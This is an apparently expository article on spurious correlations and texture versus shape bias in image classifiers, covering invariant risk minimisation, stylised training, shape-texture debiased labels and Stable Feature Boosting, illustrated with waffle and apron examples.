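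Arjovsky and colleagues prove their main guarantee for IRM on the assumption that the defining features can be recovered from the network's input, which excludes this case because thick syrup hides the grid. A network that also recognised syrup might do better. If the café poured syrup on waffles and pancakes equally often, the grid would be as reliable as before on everything without syrup, so the two cues together would be stable even though the grid alone is not. But a developer who doesn't know about the syrup may conclude that the grid is spurious instead of asking whether the classifier can still use it safely.

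The opposite mistake occurs when an incidental texture's link to the class never varies. If every shop in the data buys from the same supplier, and 95% of that supplier's aprons and 5% of its lab coats are paisley, then paisley passes the test in every shop. Adding data from another hundred of the supplier's customers would not change the result. Nobody could tell from the data that the rule will fail if the supplier changes its range.

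Developers can't create the missing variation by splitting the data they have. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random halves of a dataset have the same distribution, so comparing them reveals nothing. Splitting the images by a property instead can make the groups differ, but it can also introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relationship that the method is supposed to find.

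### How different the sources have to be

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, worked out how much variation is enough in a simplified setting, where each example is a list of numbers instead of a picture. Their condition rests on these assumptions:

- All the variables follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions.
- The label is a weighted sum of the invariant features plus noise, with the same weights in every environment.
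- The invariant features have the same distribution in every environment.
- Each spurious feature is the label multiplied by some strength, plus noise, and only these strengths differ between environments.

Under their identifiability theorem, the data determine the invariant features if and only if no other set of features of the same size, including weighted combinations, has an equally stable relationship with the label. This is nearly a restatement of their definition of "identifiable". The more useful result is a condition that guarantees identifiability, apart from some rare exceptions. The matrix of differences in strength between every pair of environments must have full rank, which means that every spurious feature and every weighted combination of spurious features must change its link with the label between at least two environments.

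The requirement about combinations is easy to overlook. Suppose aprons tend to be paisley and also tend to be blue, and the strength of each tendency varies between three shops.

| Shop | Paisley | Blue | Paisley minus blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Both links vary in strength between shops, so comparing the shops would show that either cue alone is unreliable. But the links rise and fall together, so a network can subtract one cue from the other to get a new cue that is equally predictive in all three shops. If the strength for blue in shop C were 0.3, the difference there would be 0.1, and no combination of the two cues would be equally predictive in all three.

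To satisfy the condition, developers need at least one more environment than there are spurious features. Two spurious features require three shops, and a thousand would require 1,001. Fewer can be enough when the variation has a simpler structure, and Arjovsky and colleagues often needed only two in their experiments. But Zhou and colleagues prove that no amount of data can identify the invariant features if each spurious correlation has the same strength in every environment, as with the single supplier's paisley.

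Even when the data contain enough information, extracting it may take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which trying every possibility works with a reasonable number of examples, but any fast method that worked would also solve a search problem they assume is hard. They don't derive this assumption from better-established ones. The result also concerns worst cases, so it doesn't imply that typical image datasets are intractable.

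Their experiments with artificial data support the emphasis on variety. When they increased their measure of the differences between environments from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of invariant features that a method correctly selected rose from 20% to 100%. In a separate comparison, using ten times as many examples raised that share from 70% to 100%.

The evidence from photographs is weaker. On pictures of birds whose background usually matches the kind of bird, IRM's accuracy on the hardest group rose from 74% to 86% in the high-diversity setting. But this setting was made more diverse by weakening the link between bird and background in the training pictures. Ordinary training, which doesn't compare environments, improved even more, from 68% to 84%, so much of IRM's gain probably came from having less bias to learn.

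### What outside information can settle

A written labelling rule is the most direct way to establish which cue defines a class. If the people who build a dataset specify that a waffle has a grid of raised lines, the grid defines the class. If their rule for aprons covers a bib, ties and protecting the wearer's clothes, but not fabric, a paisley pattern is incidental. The rule helps only if labellers follow it, which developers can check by giving several of them the same borderline pictures.

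Where nobody has written a rule, developers can edit pictures and ask people to label them again. Suppose editors replace the paisley on 20 aprons with plain cloth, and people still label all 20 as aprons. If the PN of paisley were 0.14 or more, that result would occur less than 5% of the time. Twenty edited pictures can thus distinguish paisley from the grid, which a million unedited pictures in the same proportions could not do. But someone has to suspect a cue before editing it, and a dataset can contain thousands of cues that nobody has thought of.

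Asking people works because people decide what counts as a waffle. Arjovsky and colleagues argue, in a dialogue at the end of their paper, that when people label pictures by looking at them and agree with one another, the right label for a given picture is the same in every environment. Ordinary training then has a good chance of success if the pictures are varied enough. They contrast this with an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy, which nobody can relabel by looking at an edited picture.

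For labels of that kind, developers need expert knowledge of how the data came about. A pathologist can say that the laboratory chooses the stain and the disease alters the glands, even if nobody can list every sign of cancer. Eisenstein recommends using similar partial knowledge for language, such as that a film review's verdict shouldn't depend on who acted in the film. Developers can turn such knowledge into a test or extra training examples. But forbidding every cue that experts can't explain would also prevent a program from finding signs of disease that they have missed.

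Experts can also help to choose environments. Lin and colleagues show that developers don't always need a ready-made division of the data if each picture comes with extra information, such as when or where it was taken. Their method uses this information to find the division in which the network's current features look least stable, then trains the network to do without the unstable ones. They prove that the method finds the invariant features if the extra information meets certain conditions, but somebody still has to judge whether it does. For example, the name of the shop would help the method identify paisley as an unstable cue, but the name of the café would lead it to reject the grid if nobody had mentioned the syrup.

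### The same ambiguity in learned goals

A similar ambiguity arises in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin, the program generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging obstacles competently. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, much as data from a second shop expose the paisley rule. Another of their programs, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*,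 Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes. They trained 108 programs to reach coloured shapes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. The training reward did not determine which new object a program should choose, but the programs chose consistently enough for a simple ranking to predict the preferred object in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Their preferences depended on which features were easiest to learn and which goals they had learned first.

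## What happens when texture is removed, balanced or kept

Developers must decide how to handle texture even when they can't determine from their data which textures define a class. They can suppress texture for every class, train the network on texture and shape together, or treat each cue according to its role. A method that improves the average score can still do worse on classes that are identified by texture, so it matters which classes each study tested.

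### Removing texture from every class

The best-known way to suppress texture comes from a 2018 paper by Geirhos and colleagues, who repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, keeps the layout of each photograph, but the surface patterns no longer predict the class. To check this, they used a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The correct class was among its five best guesses 70% of the time when it was trained and tested on ordinary photographs, but only 10% of the time when it was trained and tested on stylised ones.

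A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81% on the cue-conflict test, compared with 22% after ordinary training. It also coped better with most distortions, such as noise and low contrast, though worse with blur. But it lost 16 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs, and the researchers recovered them only by restoring the original textures to training.

| Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection score |
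|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Stylised | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7% | 75.1 |

Training on both kinds of picture also lowered a standard measure of error on corrupted photographs from 76.7 to 69.3. Geirhos and colleagues attribute these benefits to reliance on shape, because noise, rain and snow easily disturb texture but leave outlines fairly stable.

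Their own table gives some reason for doubt. The network trained only on stylised pictures had a strong shape bias but detected objects no better than the ordinary one. Detection improved only when the network was also trained on pictures with real textures.

### Why stylised pictures help

Stylising makes texture useless for predicting the class, but it also makes the training pictures much more varied. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two effects. They trained small networks on 20 ImageNet classes, adding different kinds of altered pictures to the ordinary photographs, including edge drawings, which remove texture without adding variety of style.

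All the networks scored about 87% on ordinary photographs. The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict pictures each network classified by shape and how many by texture. It also shows each network's average accuracy on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and bad weather.

| Added training pictures | By shape | By texture | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
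| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge drawings and stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge drawings blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge drawings quadrupled the number of shape answers but made the network slightly worse at classifying corrupted photographs. The most robust network was trained on blended pictures, which keep some of the original texture, and had only a modest shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes the network robust and that the shape bias is mostly a by-product.

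Another experiment used blurred pictures to adjust only the settings that rescale the internal features of the network trained on ordinary photographs. The network's accuracy under blur rose from 43% to 77%, so it must already have had features that survive blur but given them little weight. This shows that a network can become more robust without learning new shape features, although the method isn't a practical remedy because it requires knowing the corruption in advance.

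Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) later tested the link between shape bias and robustness more widely in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, which compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. Networks with a stronger shape bias were consistently less accurate on ordinary photographs. Among the networks trained without adversarial examples, shape bias correlated with better results only on sketches, cartoons and similar pictures, and only moderately. Adversarially trained networks did best on such pictures when they favoured shape and texture about equally.

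Gavrikov and Keuper also tested the networks on ImageNet-A, the collection of natural adversarial examples that Hoak and colleagues attributed to texture bias. Only strongly texture-biased networks improved significantly. This fits poorly with that explanation, although the most texture-biased network did not perform best.

Two other papers also found that increasing shape bias does not always help. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reports that as shape bias rises, networks usually cope better with changes of style but worse with noise. In *Shape-Biased CNNs Are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) used a version of ImageNet with balanced categories and found that shape is not always the better cue.

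Much of this evidence relies on the cue-conflict score, which can rise because a network has become worse at recognising texture. When Kim and colleagues compressed networks by storing their numbers less precisely, the score indicated a growing preference for shape, even though the networks were becoming less sensitive to both shape and texture. So the weak link between this score and robustness makes the score a poor target for training, but doesn't prove that recognising shape is useless.

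Corruption tests also don't address the main worry about incidental textures, which is that a texture may stop predicting the class. Noise and snow make every texture harder to see but don't change which objects have it, so a network could become robust to snow and still call every paisley garment an apron.

### Newer ways to suppress texture

Researchers still treat greater reliance on shape as an improvement. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), for instance, reports that language guidance makes image networks classify cue-conflict images by shape more often, and calls this a step towards human perception.

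Anilkumar Girija and colleagues, whose scoring assumes that the shape's class is correct, suppress texture without stylised pictures. During training, they leave each photograph unaltered, blur it, add speckle noise or shift its colours. They train a small side network to identify which of these four treatments the photograph received from the main network's features, while training the main network to prevent that identification. The main network therefore learns to discard information about blur, noise and colour shifts, which stand in for texture. It classifies the photograph by comparing the photograph's features with stored examples of typical parts, called prototypes.

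The network's use of texture fell more than its use of shape rose. On cue-conflict pictures whose shape and texture both belonged to known classes, it chose the texture's class 30% of the time, compared with 55% for an ordinary ResNet-50. It chose the shape's class 30% of the time, up from 19%, and a class that matched neither cue 40% of the time, up from 26%.

Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 99.06% to 98.16%. The researchers call this drop minimal, but it means about 29 errors instead of 15 on their 1,600 test photographs.

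The test was unlikely to reveal harm to classes that need texture. Its ten classes were airplane, bear, bicycle, bird, boat, bottle, car, cat, chair and clock. People can tell nearly all of these apart by shape, and no two differ mainly in their surface, the way waffles and pancakes do. The method might well make pairs like that harder to classify, because a network that can't distinguish a sharp photograph from a blurred one may also be unable to distinguish a waffle from one whose grid has been smoothed away. Anilkumar Girija and colleagues plan to extend the method to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which would be a much better test for this harm.

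In a class-by-class comparison, Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing texture reduced accuracy unusually sharply for some classes, including the Chesapeake Bay retriever, the sidewinder rattlesnake and the bolete, a kind of mushroom. Researchers testing a method that suppresses texture should report its accuracy on such classes separately.

Suppressing texture may also reduce accuracy more than Burgert and colleagues' averages suggest. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) compares blurring, its proxy for texture loss, with warping after estimating how much of the difference between classes each treatment destroys. When the two treatments were matched on that estimate, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which reverses the earlier ranking of shape above texture. But blurring also softens outlines,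 so texture may not account for the whole loss.

### Training on texture and shape together

Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, start from the view that a classifier needs both cues. Like Geirhos and colleagues, they repaint training photographs, but they take the new texture from another training photograph instead of a painting. The texture therefore carries information about a class, and the label gives credit to both sources:

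label = γ × (class of the shape) + (1 − γ) × (class of the texture)

The weight given to shape, γ, is set to 0.8, so a picture with the shape of a chimpanzee and the texture of a lemon counts as 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. With γ at 1, the network would learn that only shape matters, as in stylised training, and with γ at 0 it would learn that only texture matters. The network also trains on the original photographs.

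The method raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to 76.9% for a ResNet-50 and from 78.6% to 79.8% for a ResNet-152. The ResNet-152 reached 79.1% when trained for twice as long without repainted pictures, so extra training could explain part of its gain. Labelling by shape alone improved neither network.

The same ResNet-50 also improved on corrupted photographs, where its error score fell from 75.0 to 67.5. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained only on stylised pictures scored 77.3, slightly worse than a network with ordinary training.

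Li and colleagues also checked whether the network used one cue at the expense of the other. They tested it on sketches and artistic renditions, where recognition depends mostly on shape, and on two collections of textures and materials. For those two collections, they retrained only the final layer.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Shape labels only | Texture labels only | Both labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
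| Sketches | 23.8% | 27.9% | 24.3% | 28.4% |
| Cartoons, paintings and toys | 36.2% | 40.6% | 36.7% | 40.8% |
| Kylberg textures | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Flickr materials | 74.6% | 73.3% | 79.2% | 75.8% |

Training with both shape and texture labels did as well on the sketches and renditions as training with shape labels alone, and it avoided the loss on materials that came with shape labels alone. But training with texture labels alone was clearly better for materials, so using both isn't the best choice for every task.

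It isn't best for every class either. In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues found that networks trained on shape labels recognised obelisks well but did badly on fur coats, whose outline looks like that of other clothes. Networks trained on texture labels recognised brain coral well but did badly on trolleybuses, whose sides can carry any advertisement. The method uses the same γ for both kinds of class.

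Using a single γ can also produce misleading labels. If the program paints an apron's paisley onto a car, the label is 20% "apron", which rewards the network for linking paisley to aprons. If it paints a waffle's grid onto a pancake, the label is 80% "pancake", although people might now call the picture a waffle. The method corrects a general imbalance between shape and texture, but it doesn't account for whether a particular texture belongs to the class.

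Qiu and colleagues train a component that adjusts the weight of shape and texture for each picture, and report better results than earlier methods on corruptions, adversarial attacks and changes of style. It could learn to rely on texture for coral and on shape for trolleybuses. But if nearly all the aprons in the training set are paisley, little in its training would teach it to ignore that pattern.

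### Treating necessary and irrelevant cues differently

The alternative is to decide first whether a cue is necessary for the label. Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of applying the same remedy to necessary and unnecessary cues. Their experiments used language, so the results apply to texture only by analogy.

The task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. One cue was heavy overlap in wording, which has a high probability of necessity (PN). The other was an irrelevant pair of exclamation marks. The researchers added these to a quarter of the examples so that they went with the answer "neither" 90% of the time.

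One experiment used text data balanced so that neither exclamation marks nor the overlap between paired sentences predicted the label. Models were trained only on examples with one of these cues and tested on examples without it, or the reverse. This made little difference for exclamation marks, but models trained on sentence pairs with more than 80% overlap did poorly on pairs with less than 20%. The two groups of pairs require different knowledge. With little overlap, for example, a model may need to know that northern Canada is cold.

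In another experiment, they tried to delete each cue from the model's internal features. They repeatedly trained a simple detector to find the cue, then removed the information the detector had used. After about 300 rounds, the model had lost most of its information about overlap, and its accuracy on the task fell sharply. Deleting the exclamation marks barely affected accuracy. Overlap works together with word order and meaning, so deleting it also destroyed these useful combinations.

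Balancing the data can leave a cue in place. Joshi and colleagues scored how easily a detector could recover each cue, with higher scores meaning easier recovery. When they balanced the data by leaving out examples, the score for exclamation marks fell from 47.6 to 10.2, while the score for overlap barely changed, from 3.5 to 3.6. The model seems to have kept the cue it needed. Two other methods, which give less weight to examples whose labels can be predicted from the cue alone, left exclamation marks about as easy to recover as before, at 42.9 and 48.5.

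A small artificial task shows why a model would keep a cue that doesn't predict the label by itself. Each example was a sequence of ten numbers. The label depended on whether the first two were the same, but a 2 anywhere in the sequence reversed the label. Even when a 2 was equally common with both labels, the trained network clearly represented whether one was present. It needed that information to determine whether to reverse the answer.

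If the analogy holds, deleting paisley from a network's features should barely affect how well it recognizes aprons, while deleting grids should make it confuse waffles with pancakes. The closest evidence from images is Li and colleagues' result for materials, where training on shape labels lowered accuracy by about a point. Removing the lowest frequencies from tissue images, by contrast, helped because it removed coarse variation that wasn't needed to tell the classes apart.

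Balancing also works differently for the two textures. A developer can photograph equal numbers of plain and paisley aprons, and of plain and paisley lab coats. Equal numbers of pancakes with and without a grid are much harder to find, because most pancakes with a grid would be waffles. If the developer adds pancakes marked by wire cooling racks to even out the numbers, the network may learn to ignore the grid when telling pancakes from waffles.

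### Keeping an incidental cue

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) argues that discarding an incidental cue can waste useful information. Paisley may be a good sign of an apron in one shop and of a lab coat in another. A classifier can misidentify garments if it applies one shop's rule in the other.

The paper's method, Stable Feature Boosting, relearns the rule in each new environment without new labels. It first trains a classifier on features whose link to the label is stable across the training environments, using a method such as invariant risk minimisation. In a new environment, this classifier gives each picture a provisional label. Stable Feature Boosting then learns how the unstable cue relates to the provisional labels, corrects for their errors, and combines the evidence from the stable features and the unstable cue.

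For two classes, the correction is:

P(apron | paisley) = [P(provisional label "apron" | paisley) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

Here ε₁ is the share of aprons that get the right provisional label, and ε₀ is the share of lab coats that do. The program can estimate both from the stable classifier's probabilities, if those are accurate.

Suppose a new shop sells equal numbers of aprons and lab coats, but only 10% of its paisley garments are aprons. A classifier that looks for a bib and waist ties gives the right provisional label to 75% of each class. Among the paisley garments, it labels 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 30% as aprons. The correction gives (0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.10, which is the true share. This shows, without any hand-labelled garments from the shop, that paisley now suggests a lab coat.

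To combine the cues, the program multiplies their odds, with an adjustment if the classes aren't equally common. If the garment seems to have a bib and ties, those features alone give odds of 3 to 1 in favour of "apron". Paisley alone gives odds of 9 to 1 against, so the combined odds are 3 to 1 against.

The proof assumes that the stable features and the unstable cue are independent within each class and environment. This assumption would fail if a busy print made the ties harder to see. The classifier would then make more mistakes on paisley aprons than on plain ones, and a correction based on average error rates would be wrong. The stable features must also predict the label better than chance in the new environment, or the provisional labels contain no information.

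In an artificial test much like this example, ordinary training reached 10% accuracy, the stable features alone reached 75%, and the full method reached 89%. The best possible accuracy was 90%. On digits with misleading colours, the method raised accuracy from 71% to 88%. It also worked on artificial data that violated the independence assumption, and the researchers don't fully know why.

The gains were smaller on more realistic pictures. On a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, adapting to the new kind of picture raised accuracy by two to three points. On Camelyon17, a medical dataset, Stable Feature Boosting did no better than other well-tuned methods. The method can help only where the stable features make errors, and the artificial tests were designed so that those features were wrong a quarter of the time.

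### The waffle and the apron

Developers of a classifier that must separate waffles from pancakes should keep the grid and train the network to use it together with other cues. The training pictures should include steaks with grill marks, so that the network learns that a grid alone isn't enough to identify a waffle, and waffles partly covered with cream, so that it learns to recognize them when little of the grid is visible.

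If the developers suppress texture instead, a large loss of accuracy on a few classes may barely change the average. Food-101 has 250 validation pictures of each of its 101 foods. Suppose a network classifies all of them correctly, but after texture suppression it mistakes half the waffles for pancakes and half the pancakes for waffles. It now does no better than chance at telling the two apart, yet its overall accuracy has fallen by only about one percentage point. To find the error, developers need to count how often the network confuses these two classes before and after the change. They can also smooth away the grid in some waffle pictures, ask people to label the results, and check whether the network's labels change when people's do.

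Developers should vary the fabric of aprons and lab coats without changing the labels, for example by photographing or editing the same garment in many prints. This applies the idea behind stylised training, but only to classes where people have agreed that the print doesn't matter. If the network still relies on paisley, its answers will change when only the fabric does, and most of its errors will be on plain aprons and paisley lab coats.

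A developer with many unlabelled pictures from a new shop could let the network use paisley through Stable Feature Boosting. Before relying on the adapted network, the developer should label a small sample from that shop and check whether it makes more mistakes than a network that uses only the bib and ties. If it does, the developer should leave paisley out.
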